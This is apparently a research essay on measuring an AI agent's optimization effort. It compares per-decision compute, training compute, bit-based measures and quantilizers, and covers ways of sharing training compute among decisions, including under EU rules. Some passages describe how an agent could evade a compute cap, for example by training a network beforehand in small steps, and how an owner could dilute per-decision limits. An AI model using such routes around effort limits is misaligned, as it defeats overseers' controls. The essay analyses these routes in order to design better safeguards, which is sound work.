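Yudkowsky called evolution stupid by human standards, even though engineers couldn't yet build a butterfly, because evolution had used far more time and material. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* he added that human engineers with 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments would make products far superior to biology. This judgement counts all of evolution's past trials but not the resources a finished butterfly uses to function.

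He also admitted there that dividing by resources was handwaving. Suppose one mind scores twice as high as another on his scale and uses twice as many FLOP. Their ratios of score to FLOP are equal, but one of them may be the product of much more optimization. He thought he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which the better of two performers with the same resources ranks higher. An ordering isn't enough to set an effort limit, which has to be a particular number.

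Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued against judging a system only by its skill. Developers can raise a system's skill with priors, meaning knowledge built into the system, or with experience, which is mostly training data. For example, a program could store past situations and answer each new one with the action for the most similar stored case. It would hardly generalize, but it could master any video game for which developers can generate unlimited data. In another example, an engineer solves an IQ-test puzzle and writes the solution down as a program. The engineer did the thinking, and the program is no more intelligent than the paper a proof is written on.

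Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play in the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions found strategies that reliably beat it. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) condenses this to the speed of acquiring a skill divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in priors required.

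Chollet measures a system's priors for a task by

P = (H(Sol) − H(Sol | IS₀)) / H(Sol)

H(Sol) is the length of the shortest program that solves the task well enough. H(Sol | IS₀) is the length of the shortest program that produces this solution from the system's initial state. If the shortest solution is 10,000 bits long and the initial state leaves 2,000 bits to specify, P is 0.8.

This formula measures information, which can be very different from computation. Chollet doesn't apply it to tablebases, but they show the difference. The shortest program that plays seven-piece endgames perfectly contains little more than the rules and an instruction to search to the end of the game. Because H sets no limit on running time, a system that starts with only the rules gets about the same P as one that starts with all 18.4 terabytes of tables. Chollet's argument supports counting what went into a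 system before its test, but his formula for priors would leave out most of the optimization that a tablebase stores.

### Free precomputation in cryptography

Cryptographers have debated whether to count the computation used to prepare an attack. Under a common definition, an encryption system has 128-bit security if no attack that takes 2¹²⁸ steps or fewer has a high chance of success. Bernstein and Lange (2013) argued in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* that several widely used systems fail this definition even though their users have nothing to worry about. The definition counts the computation needed to run an attack but not the computation needed to find it.

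One of these systems is the elliptic curve NIST P-256. According to Bernstein's slides on the work, an attack on such a curve runs in 2⁸⁵ steps, but finding the attack takes more than 2¹²⁸. A standard method with a precomputed table accounts for both numbers. With a table of T entries, recovering one secret key takes about √(2²⁵⁶ / T) steps, but building the table takes about √(2²⁵⁶ · T). A table of 2⁸⁵ entries therefore shortens an attack from 2¹²⁸ steps to about 2⁸⁵, after roughly 2¹⁷⁰ steps of preparation. By the break-even formula for trained networks, an attacker would have to recover about 6 trillion keys before the table saved any work.

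Bernstein and Lange analysed four changes to how the definitions measure feasibility, and recommended two. One replaces running time with the area of a chip multiplied by the time it runs, so a huge table increases the total even if the attack reads little of it. The other counts only attacks that someone could feasibly construct. They advised against requiring a single method that works for keys of every size. Bernstein granted that this would stop the attacks, but it would force cryptographers to rewrite many theorems and give up precise statements about particular systems.

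A measure of effort that counts chip area would include the memory that holds an agent's weights, and it would need no record of training. A tablebase would score high because of its size, but a trained network would get the same score as one of the same size with random weights.

Leaving out training compute makes a trained network's decisions look less optimized than they are, because the network has already been trained. This is the opposite of the error in the P-256 case, where the definition leaves out the work of building a table that nobody has built and so makes the attack look more dangerous than it is.

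Once someone has finished the precomputation, though, the work it required no longer protects anyone. In 2015, Adrian and colleagues spent about a week on precomputation for one set of 512-bit parameters that many servers shared. They could then break an individual connection in about a minute. For people who used those servers, the time needed to break each connection mattered more than the time spent on precomputation.

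### The case for leaving past compute out

As with the time penalty, a penalty for compute that a developer has already spent doesn't change which plan the agent prefers. A comment on Yudkowsky's economic essay gives a more general reason, which is that something is a resource only if an agent could use it for several goals and using it for one makes it unavailable for the others. The next second of computation fits this definition, but last year's training run doesn't, because the agent can no longer choose how to use that compute.

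Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian left the cost of preparation out of a formal theory of rational agents. A perfectly rational agent might need unlimited time to think, so in 1995 they asked which program makes the best use of a given machine. They called such a program bounded optimal:

l* = argmax over l in L_M of V(l, M, E)

L_M is the set of programs that machine M can run, and V is the expected utility of running program l on M in the environment E. Slow computation lowers V if it makes the agent miss a deadline, and limited memory excludes programs that are too large. Neither V nor L_M accounts for the compute needed to find the best program, l*, so a lookup table is the right program to install if it fits in memory and gives the best results.

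Bounded optimality is a standard of quality, so a bounded-optimal agent needn't be mild. It gets as much expected utility as its machine allows. One idea from bounded optimality does apply to effort measures, which is that an assessment of a program should depend on what happens when it runs.

If two files contained exactly the same weights, one produced by a long training run and the other by an extremely unlikely accident, the two agents would behave identically in every situation. They would therefore pose the same risk despite the difference in training compute. Even if such accidents never happen in practice, training compute is evidence of what an agent will do, not part of its present effort. That evidence is useful when nobody can read the weights, because a long training run suggests that they contain a lot of optimization.

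Training compute may also have been spent on a different objective. Suppose one developer spends 10²⁴ FLOP training a network to predict recordings of ordinary people at work, and another spends 10²⁰ FLOP rewarding a network for making sure that a simulated car is pink. The first network is probably the milder agent, but if training compute counts, its measured effort is about 10,000 times that of the second.

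In *Measuring Optimization Power*, also from 2008, Yudkowsky used Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, to distinguish two ways of counting optimization. The programmers' optimization was done once, when they built Deep Blue, while the program had a new problem to solve in each game. Leaving out the programmers' work matters little for Deep Blue, because it searched heavily during every game. But a searchless network computes so little for each decision that leaving out its training leaves almost nothing for an effort limit to measure.

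### Measuring how narrow the result is

Yudkowsky's scale for what a system achieves, optimization power, makes no reference to compute:

bits = −log₂(share of possible outcomes at least as good as the actual one)

An outcome gets about 20 bits of optimization if only one random outcome in a million would be at least as good. The same formula works for actions. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (mattmacdermott, 2023) reviews several measures of this kind. Under the basic one, the second-best of eight options gets 2 bits, because a quarter of the options are at least as good. In a chess position with 32 legal moves and a single best one, playing that move gets 5 bits, whether the player searched for it, ran a network or looked it up.

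Some readers thought the measure already accounted for compute. In a discussion of how to measure optimisation power, one argued that a system that calculates forever and achieves nothing would score zero. But this penalises computation only when it spoils the result, so a wasteful system that succeeds still gets a full score. Dividing the score by time doesn't solve the problem either. A commenter on a rerun of Yudkowsky's post observed that the score would then rise with clock speed, though a desk calculator doesn't become intelligent by running a billion times faster.

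Bits don't track difficulty either. A reader of the economic essay imagined a task in which a program must write 10 million binary digits, with neighbouring digits always the same. Only two sequences qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. Writing a pleasant song as a file of the same length scores fewer bits, because many more files qualify. But composing is hard, while a few lines of code solve the first task. Yudkowsky replied that the digits would be harder for someone who tried random sequences and learned only whether each had succeeded.

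A later commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* distinguished power from effort. Power is the effect a mind has on the world, whatever happens inside it, while effort depends on how the mind searches and the resources the search uses. Bits measure power, so they don't strictly measure effort. But they may be closer to what a designer wants to limit, because guards and spare cars are objectionable results no matter how hard the agent worked to think of them.

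For a robot, comparing outcomes with ordinary, competent behaviour would be much more informative than comparing them with random outcomes. A robot with 17 joints and ten settings for each can choose among 10¹⁷ combinations at every step, and most of them would soon make it fall over. Measured against random outcomes, walking to the car would therefore score an enormous number of bits, and posting guards might add only a small fraction to that score.

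### Quantilizers

In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed an agent of this kind, called a quantilizer. It starts with a base distribution γ over actions, which might describe how people usually do the task. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the best ones, up to a total base probability of q. It then draws one of these at random, in proportion to γ.

With q = 0.01, the agent samples from the best 1 per cent of the base distribution. Each action in this group becomes 100 times as likely as before, and all other actions get probability zero. In general, no action's probability rises by more than a factor of 1/q. If c(a) is the harm done by action a, and harm is never negative, then

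Σ p_q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a) · c(a)

where p_q is the quantilizer's distribution. Its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base, and the designer doesn't need to know what the harms are. If one person in a million would use a drastic plan to keep a car pink, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would use one at most once in 10,000 tries. A maximizer would use it every time if it had the highest expected utility.

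Relative to γ, the quantilizer narrows its choice by log₂(1/q) bits, which is about 6.6 bits at q = 0.01. The guarantee weakens quickly over several steps. If the agent quantilizes ten successive choices separately with q = 0.1, the factor in the guarantee can reach 10¹⁰.

A cap on search can provide the same kind of guarantee. Suppose an agent draws n complete plans independently from γ and carries out the best one. It can choose a particular plan a only if a is among the n draws, and the probability of that is at most n · γ(a). The agent's expected harm is therefore at most n times that of a single draw from γ. A limit on per-decision compute thus limits the expected harm from an agent that only samples and selects, but only relative to the policy that supplies the plans.

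### When the base distribution is itself trained

Nobody can write down every way to paint a car, so a developer would have to train a network to represent γ. The effect on the guarantee depends on the training objective.

A network that imitates people roughly preserves the guarantee if it is accurate about rare plans. If the network gives a drastic plan a probability of one in 10,000 when the true probability is one in a million, the bound at q = 0.01 rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100. Such errors are hard to detect because rare plans hardly appear in the data.

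Training by reward can remove the protection altogether. A policy that learned to post guards in simulation might give such plans a probability of 0.9. The bound then rules out nothing, and a quantilizer that posts guards barely departs from its base, γ. The optimization is now in γ itself, so a measure relative to γ doesn't count it.

Repeated quantilizing can have the same effect. Suppose a developer starts with a base that imitates people, runs a quantilizer with q = 0.1, trains a new base on its choices and repeats the cycle. Each round narrows the choice by only 3.3 bits, but after six rounds a plan that began with a probability of one in a million can have a probability of 1. The cycle resembles AlphaZero's training, with the quantilizer in place of the tree search. Taylor's bound still holds if the developer measures against the original base, but the six rounds then add up to about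 20 bits, or a factor of a million.

Training that improves only the ranking of actions does not affect the bound, which holds however the agent ranks them. A developer could use 10²⁵ FLOP to improve estimates of utility without changing the factor 1/q. If an agent used AlphaZero's policy network as its base and its value network to rank actions, more training of the policy network could make the bound useless, but more training of the value network would leave it unchanged. A total for training compute would count both kinds of training together.

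### Five test cases

The works discussed so far don't compare these measures on a common set of cases, but the results mostly follow from the definitions.

| Case | Training and per-decision compute | Per-decision compute alone | Narrowing in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tablebase | Five months of computation and a lookup | A few lookups | At most 5 for a choice among 32 moves |
| Failed training run of 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | One forward pass | About 0 on average |
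| Equally skilled networks, trained with 10²⁰ and 10²³ FLOP | A thousandfold difference | The same, if they are the same size | The same, if they make the same choices |
| 10,000 copies of one network | One training run or 10,000, depending on the convention | Rises with every copy in use | The same for each copy |
| A person who paints a car | Includes billions of years of evolution | Perhaps an hour of thought | Few compared with other people, very many compared with random movement |

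The tablebase is the clearest case in which per-decision compute leaves out the work behind a choice. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* suggested that its argument had an odd implication: a program can now play checkers correctly, as deterministically as water runs downhill, so playing checkers apparently requires no optimization power. Another replied that a known solution may still have taken optimization to produce. Measured in bits, the program scores the same as a person who finds the same moves by hard thought. But the tablebase also shows that a large amount of stored optimization can be harmless, since a tablebase can only pick moves in a game.

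A failed training run can use a lot of compute without storing any optimization in the weights. If a mistake in the settings leaves a network no better than a random one, we can't infer how strongly it acts from the 10²⁴ FLOP used to train it. Yudkowsky's wording avoids this problem because he wrote of the earlier optimization *required* for a result, and random play requires none.

Counting only the required compute would also give the two equally skilled networks the same score, equal to the least compute known to be enough to train one. That score would fall whenever researchers found a way to train one with less. If someone reached the same skill with 10¹⁹ FLOP, the measured effort of both networks would drop tenfold, although their weights and behaviour had not changed. Even if the networks do equally well on one test, the one with more training might do better in unfamiliar situations,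 and it would then store more optimization than the test measured.

A developer can run more agents by copying a trained one, without any new training. Yudkowsky noted in his economic essay that two copies of a file are worth about as much as one, which suggests counting the training run once. But every copy depends on all of that training, so if there are 10,000 copies, it would be arbitrary to assign all of it to one and none to the rest. Measuring bits for each decision doesn't account for copies either. If each of 10,000 quantilizers has a one in 10,000 chance of using a drastic plan, then on average one of them will use one. The limit on each agent therefore has to become stricter as the number of copies grows.

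Human instincts are stored optimization too. *Thou Art Godshatter*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, gives the example of eating sugary food in autumn. The calories can become fat that helps an animal survive the winter, mate in spring and have young in summer. The animal doesn't have to work this out, because an apple tastes good. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky distinguished human brains, which natural selection made, from human thoughts, which it didn't. A plan to paint a car is a thought, so natural selection didn't make it, although it made the brain that produces the plan.

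If evolution counts toward effort, it contributes about the same amount for a person who paints a car and stops as for a fanatic who then guards it for life, so counting it doesn't help identify the fanatic. Hours of thought are more informative because the fanatic probably plans for longer, but someone could also stand guard out of habit, with little thought. The difference is obvious when we compare both people with what people usually do after agreeing to paint a car, since stopping is common and guarding the car for life is extremely rare.

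This comparison seems better for keeping an agent mild than either way of counting compute, and it doesn't require adding up the compute used in training or evolution. But it needs a base distribution that hasn't been heavily optimized for the task, and a reward-trained policy can't serve as its own base. Without such a base, a large training run at least suggests that an agent may be acting on a strongly optimized policy even if it uses little compute per decision.

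## How could training compute be shared out among decisions?

The simplest way to share out training compute is to divide it equally among decisions. If training used T units of compute and the agent makes N decisions in its lifetime, each decision is assigned T/N units in addition to the compute used to make it.

ChessBench is a good worked example because Ruoss and colleagues report the search time used to produce its training data. Stockfish would have needed 8,864 days, or 766 million seconds, to make all the evaluations one after another.

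| Moves the network plays | Labelling time per move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 766 million seconds |
| 1 million | 766 seconds |
| 511 million | 1.5 seconds |
| 1 billion | 0.77 seconds |
| 100 billion | 0.008 seconds |

A program that ran the same Stockfish search during play would need about 1.5 seconds per move. The network saves that time, so after about 511 million moves, or 13 million games at 40 moves each, it has saved as much time as the labelling took. The data set contains about 530 million positions, so the network has to replace roughly one search per training position to break even, which is consistent with the earlier lower bound.

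This break-even point is too favourable to the network, because the network plays about 400 Elo points worse than the search it replaces. The calculation also includes only the compute used for labelling, not for training. Training the largest network took 10 million steps of 4,096 examples, each 79 tokens long, or about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP by the usual formula of six operations per weight per token. Adding this to the labelling compute would require converting Stockfish's processor time to FLOP, and there is no standard rate for that because Stockfish works mostly with integers.

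Other rules give very different figures for the same network. The table applies five of them to the millionth move of a network that will play a billion moves.

| Rule | What the move carries | Charge for the millionth move | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share | T/N | 0.77 seconds | Comparing the total cost of two systems |
| Marginal cost | Whatever one more move adds to training | 0 | Deciding whether to use a finished network again |
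| First use | All of T for the first move, nothing for later ones | 0 | Deciding whether to train at all |
| Replacement cost | The search a less trained agent would need to match it | Under 1.5 seconds on average | Limiting a trained agent |
| Shapley split | Credit for part of the playing strength | No time, only rating points | Explaining where strength comes from |

### Tarjan's amortized analysis

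In 1985, Robert Tarjan's *Amortized Computational Complexity* set out an exact method for spreading a large amount of computation over many operations. A standard example is a list stored in a block of memory with a fixed number of slots. Adding an item normally takes one step, but when the block is full, the program must first copy everything to a new block twice as large. Adding a ninth item to a full block of eight therefore takes nine steps.

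Suppose that the program charges three steps for every item it adds. One step pays for writing the item, and the other two go into savings. The block of eight came into use when the fifth item arrived, so items five to eight have saved eight steps between them, which is exactly enough to copy eight items. In general, if operation i takes tᵢ steps and Φᵢ is the balance after it, the charge is

aᵢ = tᵢ + Φᵢ − Φᵢ₋₁

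Adding this up over m operations gives

Σ tᵢ = Σ aᵢ + Φ₀ − Φₘ

If the balance starts at zero and never becomes negative, the actual number of steps can't exceed the number charged, so each added item takes at most three steps on average. This limit doesn't depend on chance or on when the program stops, because the quick operations always come before the slow one whose extra steps they cover. An analyst needs to know which operations are allowed, how many steps each takes and where the sequence starts.

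Training reverses this order. The expensive operation comes first, so the balance stands at −T before the agent has made a single decision. With a charge of T/N per decision, the balance after n decisions is

−T · (1 − n/N)

It reaches zero only at n = N, so the guarantee holds only for a sequence whose length is known in advance. If a developer expects the ChessBench network to play a billion moves and assigns 0.77 seconds of labelling time to each, but retires it after a million, those moves will account for only 0.1 per cent of the labelling time.

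A developer could avoid forecasting the number of decisions by assigning each successive decision a smaller share of the total training compute, T. If decision n is assigned T / (n(n + 1)), the first n shares add up to T · (1 − 1/(n + 1)), which approaches T but never exceeds it. The first ChessBench move would be assigned 383 million seconds and the millionth less than a thousandth of a second. The same network makes both moves, so this difference is not evidence of how strongly it optimizes.

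The developer could also recalculate the equal share after every move. The shares would always add up to T, but each past move's share would keep falling. This is a problem for an effort limit, which requires a figure before the agent acts.

### Charging nothing, or charging the first decision

A finished network needs no more training to make one more decision, so the marginal training compute is zero and only the forward passes count. This is the right figure for a user deciding whether to ask another question, but adding it up over any number of decisions still leaves out the training compute, T.

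The marginal cost is zero only because the network already exists. A developer who expects more decisions may train for longer. Under the cheapest plan for Hex, derived earlier from Jones's exchange rate, the best amount of training grows in proportion to N to the power 0.46. Each additional expected decision therefore adds

0.46 · T/N

to the training budget, a little less than half of an equal share. A planner should count this amount even though a user of the finished network shouldn't.

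The opposite approach assigns all of the training compute to the first decision that uses the network. The first ChessBench move then gets all 766 million seconds, and later moves get none. This looks arbitrary for a chess network, but it could stop an agent from getting around a compute cap by training a network in advance. In the earlier example, an agent with a cap of 10⁷ FLOP per decision trained a network with 10¹⁵ FLOP in small steps. Under this rule, the first decision that uses the network exceeds the cap by a factor of 100 million, so the agent can't make it.

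The rule works less well with a penalty than with a cap, because an agent could accept the penalty on one unimportant decision and then use the network without further penalty. If it expects to make a billion important decisions, even a very large single penalty may be worth accepting.

### Replacement cost

Replacement cost measures the effort behind a decision by what training achieved instead of how much compute training used. The effort is the amount of search that a chosen, less trained reference agent would need to match the trained agent's decision.

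At the rate Jones measured in Hex, a network with 100 times the reference agent's training can choose in one pass a move that the reference agent needs about 225 passes to find. If one pass takes 500,000 FLOP, the reference agent would need about 1.1 × 10⁸ FLOP to reach the same decision.

How much search extra training compute can replace depends on how well the agents play. At the rates Villalobos and Atkinson found, a hundredfold increase in training compute would replace about a 1,600-fold increase in search for weak players and about a 25-fold increase for strong ones. Both figures extrapolate beyond the range they measured.

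Replacement cost doesn't depend on N, which makes it attractive for an effort limit. Suppose the hundredfold increase raised training compute from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP. The additional training divided equally among decisions falls as the network makes more of them, while the replacement cost stays the same:

| Decisions | Equal share of the additional training (FLOP) | Replacement cost per decision (FLOP) |
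|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 9.9 × 10¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10⁸ |
| 880 million | 1.1 × 10⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁸ |
| 88 billion | 1.1 × 10⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁸ |

Replacement costs don't add up to the training compute. After 88 billion decisions, they total 100 times the compute used for the additional training. That excess is why the training was worthwhile, but it also means that replacement cost measures a benefit and can't be used to divide T among decisions.

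Averages also hide large differences between decisions. To measure a single decision, a researcher could give the reference agent larger and larger searches until it settles on the trained agent's choice. One match isn't enough, because an agent that picks at random among 30 legal moves will agree about once in 30 tries. Sandmann and colleagues ran a similar test on Leela's forgotten puzzles, and the search needed varied widely between puzzles. In the fortress position that Stockfish misjudged, the amount of search needed to replace the network has no known upper limit.

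Measuring every decision would require running all the searches that training had made unnecessary, so in practice an auditor could test only a sample. The result would also depend on the choice of reference agent. An untrained network would need an enormous search to match almost any chess network, because it can evaluate a position only by searching to the end of the game. Last year's version of the same network might need to search only a few dozen positions.

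For ChessBench, the obvious comparison is with Stockfish, which labelled the training data. Stockfish searched for 1.5 seconds per position and played much better than the network, so a shorter search would match the network's strength. If 0.15 seconds were enough, the network would have to choose about 5 billion moves before the search time it replaced equalled the time spent on labelling.

### Dividing credit with Shapley values

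Training and search often make each other more effective, so their separate contributions don't add up to their combined effect. In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint result among the participants. The method adds the participants one at a time, records how much each improves the result, and averages these improvements over every possible order.

Suppose a program with neither training nor search has a rating of 0. Search alone raises it to 400, training alone to 1,500, and both together to 2,100. Training adds 1,500 points if it comes first and 1,700 if it comes second, so its credit is the average, 1,600. Search adds 400 points if it comes first and 600 if it comes second, so its credit is 500.

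Hamrick and colleagues tested two uses of search during MuZero's training, computing training targets and choosing moves. The median score was 46.7 per cent with neither use, 68.5 with search for targets only, 66.7 with search for moves only, and 90.3 with both. We can credit each use with the average of its gain when added alone and its gain when added to the other. Search for targets then gets (21.8 + 23.6)/2, or 22.7 points, and search for moves gets 20.9, which together make up the whole gain of 43.6 points.

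These credits are measured in points of performance, so in the invented example training gets 76 per cent of the credit whether it took 10¹² FLOP or 10²⁴. The percentages also depend on the scale used to measure performance. Dividing up winning chances would give different percentages from dividing up Elo points, because an Elo gain adds little to the chance of beating an opponent who is already almost certain to lose. Shapley values can help explain what made a system strong, but they don't show how much training compute to assign to each decision.

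Shapley's method can also divide the training compute T if the participants are the decisions themselves. Any group of decisions needs the training only once, so in every order the first decision adds T and the others add nothing. Each of the N decisions comes first in 1/N of the possible orders, so its average share is T/N. The equal share is therefore the average of the first-use rule over all orders.

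### Who controls the number of decisions?

Dividing training compute equally among decisions favours owners who run the most copies of a network, because each decision's share shrinks as the number of decisions grows. Suppose a regulator limits ChessBench networks to one second of labelling per move. A network that plays a million moves has a share of 766 seconds per move, but its owner could reduce this to 0.77 seconds by having the network play another 999 million meaningless moves against itself. At the 57 milliseconds per move that Ruoss and colleagues measured, this would take a thousand AI chips about 16 hours. The network would then comply without having changed, although total compute would have risen.

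The owner may also be able to redefine a decision. A language model's decision might be a token, an answer or a whole task. If a typical answer has 400 tokens, the number of decisions, N, is 400 times as large when each token counts as a decision as when each answer does. A developer could avoid this problem by dividing training compute in proportion to the compute each decision uses, so that splitting a task into smaller parts doesn't change its total share. But an answer with 2,000 tokens of reasoning would then be assigned about 100 times as much training compute as an immediate 20-token answer. If both answers are equally good, the immediate one presumably depends more on stored optimization, so it should be assigned more training compute than the longer one.

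### Training that serves unlike tasks

A general language model might be used both to write a thank-you note and to check a mathematical proof. Dividing training compute equally among uses assigns each task a share of all the training, even though writing the note may need only a small part of what the model learned.

Economists have a similar problem when they divide the cost of an airport runway among the aircraft that use it, because large aircraft need a longer runway than small ones. In 1973, Littlechild and Owen showed that Shapley's method gives a simple answer. All aircraft share the cost of the first stretch, and only those that need the next stretch share the cost of extending it.

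Suppose that notes need a model trained with 10²² FLOP, proofs need one trained with 10²⁴, and a single model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP does a billion of each. All 2 billion tasks share the first 10²² FLOP, which comes to 5 × 10¹² per task. Only the proofs share the rest, which adds 9.9 × 10¹⁴ per proof. An equal split would assign about 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to every task, which is 100 times as much for a note.

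To apply this rule, a developer would have to know how much training each task needs, perhaps from a series of models of different sizes. The tasks may also need different kinds of training instead of different amounts. KataGo's developer, for example, added training games with rings of stones to counter one attack, and most later games never reach such a position. A developer can test directly whether a decision depends on some part of the data by training again without that part, but this can take almost as much compute as the original run.

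### Compute inherited from a teacher

In distillation, most of the optimization may have happened in another system. Ruoss and colleagues' networks learned from Stockfish 16, whose evaluation network had learned from the values of an earlier Stockfish. That version relied on rules that people had written. The 8,864 days include only the last of these steps.

Charging a student for all of its teacher's training has an awkward consequence. If one teacher has 100 students, the same training run appears 100 times in the total. A consistent alternative treats each label as one of the teacher's decisions. If the student learns from M labels, its training compute is

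T_student = T_own + M · (c + T_teacher / N_teacher)

Here T_own is the compute used to fit the student, c is the compute the teacher uses to produce one label, and N_teacher is the number of outputs the teacher produces in its lifetime. The same formula can apply to the teacher's own teacher.

Suppose a teacher model took 10²⁴ FLOP to train and will produce 10¹² answers at 10¹² FLOP each. Training a student model on a billion of those answers takes 10²² FLOP.

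| What counts for the student | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Fitting the student | 1.0 × 10²² |
| Fitting, and producing the answers | 1.1 × 10²² |
| Fitting, producing the answers, and an equal share of the teacher's training | 1.2 × 10²² |
| Fitting, producing the answers, and all of the teacher's training | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |

The first three results are close because the student used only a thousandth of the teacher's output. They could still understate what the student learned. If the student learned most of the teacher's skill from those billion answers, it stores much more optimization than the figure of 1.2 × 10²² FLOP reflects.

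### Failed runs and reused data

Jones trained about 200 networks for the Hex study, using about 500 hours of graphics card time. One network can learn near-perfect play on the 9×9 board in just under three hours on a single card. Someone who downloads the best network could count its training compute as three hours, for that network alone, or as 500 hours, for the whole study.

The smaller figure seems fairer here because Jones trained many of the networks on smaller boards or made them weak on purpose to measure a trend. But if a developer trains 200 equally large networks from different random starting points and releases only the best, the other 199 runs were part of the search for it. Whether a discarded run was an experiment or a rejected candidate depends on what the developer intended, and the released weights contain no record of that intention.

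Reused data cause the opposite problem, because the same compute could be assigned to several networks. Ruoss and colleagues trained networks with 9, 136 and 270 million weights on labels from the same search. Dividing the search time equally would assign 2,955 days to each network. They also published the data, so anyone who trains a fourth network on the same labels would reduce the first three shares, even without knowing about those networks.

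### What regulators and companies count

Regulators and companies already publish rules for counting compute, though for other purposes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to add up training compute under the EU's AI Act. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures the energy that Google's Gemini assistant uses per prompt. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) gives emissions for one of the company's language models. The Green Software Foundation, an industry body, has a carbon specification for AI, and ARC Prize reports what its tests cost per task.

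| Account | What it includes | What it leaves out | Rule for dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Pre-training, fine-tuning and private synthetic data | Training of distillation teachers, public synthetic data, failed experiments, use after release | None |
| Elsworth and colleagues | Processors, idle machines and data-centre overhead; for emissions, also chip manufacture | Training, outside networks, users' devices | Serving energy per prompt, reported as a median |
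| Mistral AI | Electricity, hardware manufacture and other upstream emissions | Users' devices, in the figure per response | A total for the model and a separate marginal figure per response |
| Green Software Foundation | Electricity and hardware manufacture | Training, in the score for users of a model | Emissions per unit of use |
| ARC Prize | The price of running a model on the test | Training as a separate item | Total price divided by the number of tasks |

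### Training compute in EU law

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so may pose systemic risk, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. As a general rule, the European Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. They may calculate it by multiplying the number of chips by running time, peak speed and average utilization, or from the number of weights and training tokens. The estimate may be off by up to 30 per cent.

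The compute used to generate synthetic data counts toward training compute if the data aren't publicly accessible. This includes discarded samples, so if a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. By this logic, AlphaZero's self-play searches would count toward its training, though a chess program isn't a general-purpose model.

Providers need not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because they may be unable to tell such data from other public text. If the rules covered chess, a developer who trained a new network on the published ChessBench labels would not have to count the 8,864 days of search used to produce them, but a developer who repeated the same searches in private would have to count them all.

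The guidelines also let providers leave out the training of a distillation teacher. In the example above, the student would count as 1.1 × 10²² FLOP if the teacher's answers were private and 1.0 × 10²² if they were public. But if a model starts from another model's weights, or merges several sets of weights, all the compute used to train those weights counts toward its total. A developer who cut a large model down to a smaller one would therefore have to include the large model's 10²⁴ FLOP, while one who distilled an equally capable student could leave it out.

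Providers need not count evaluations, reward models, or experiments that helped only because people learned from them, so most failed runs count toward nobody's total. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), an earlier draft, also left out small test runs and the tuning of training settings. It didn't mention distillation teachers. Because a provider who buys synthetic data may not know how many samples the seller rejected, it allowed a reasonable estimate.

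The total training compute is never divided by the number of decisions the model makes. This makes sense for a capability threshold, because a share per decision would let a model fall below the threshold as it became more popular. The European Commission states in its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* that they aren't legally binding but will guide how it uses its enforcement powers, which began on 2 August 2026.

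Anyone who wants a share per decision can calculate it from the earlier estimates for a language model with P weights and D training tokens, 6PD FLOP for training and 2P for each generated token. The training share per token equals the running cost when the model has generated

6PD / 2P = 3D

tokens, or three times as many as it trained on. One of the European Commission's examples has 3.8 billion weights and trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Its training share would fall to the level of its running cost after about 10 trillion generated tokens, or 25 billion answers of 400 tokens. With fewer answers than that, a measure based on running cost alone would miss more than half of the compute.

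### Energy and carbon per query

Elsworth and colleagues estimated that the median Gemini text prompt uses 0.24 watt-hours. They measured power at the machines, including those running supporting models that route prompts or rank answers, and left measuring training to future work.

Google's method still has to divide some shared energy use among prompts. A chip processes several prompts at once, and Google keeps spare machines running in case demand rises or other machines fail. Idle machines aren't tied to particular prompts, so the method spreads their energy over all the prompts that the service handles. The full method gives 4,167 prompts per kilowatt-hour, while counting only the active AI chips would give 10,000. The choice of what to include therefore changes the result by a factor of 2.4, even before training is counted. For Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights, two published methods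 give results that differ by a factor of about six.

The median of 0.24 watt-hours describes a typical prompt, but it isn't an equal share of the total energy. A few very long prompts can raise the average well above the median, so multiplying the median by the number of prompts would probably give too low a total. The median also fell by a factor of 33 in one year, so an energy limit that just allowed one median prompt at the start of that year would have allowed 33 at the end, presumably from better models.

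Mistral AI reports a footprint of 20.4 kilotonnes of CO₂ equivalent for Mistral Large 2, plus 1.14 grams for each further response of 400 tokens. It describes the first figure as the footprint of training but also says that it applies after 18 months of use, so that figure probably includes some inference.

Mistral AI doesn't give the number of responses, so nobody can calculate each response's equal share from the statement. If all 20.4 kilotonnes came from training, the share would be 20.4 grams after one billion responses, about 18 times the marginal figure, and would fall to the marginal figure after about 18 billion.

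Mistral AI also proposes a third indicator, the ratio of inference to total life-cycle impact, as a check that training has been amortized. This ratio would be enough to recover the missing share. If inference makes up a fraction r of the total and each response adds m, then the rest of the life cycle adds

m · (1/r − 1)

per response. At m = 1.14 grams and r = 0.5, this is another 1.14 grams, and at r = 0.1 it is about 10. Mistral AI suggests that companies could be required to publish the first two indicators, while this one could remain optional.

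The Green Software Foundation's general formula for software is

(E × I + M) per R

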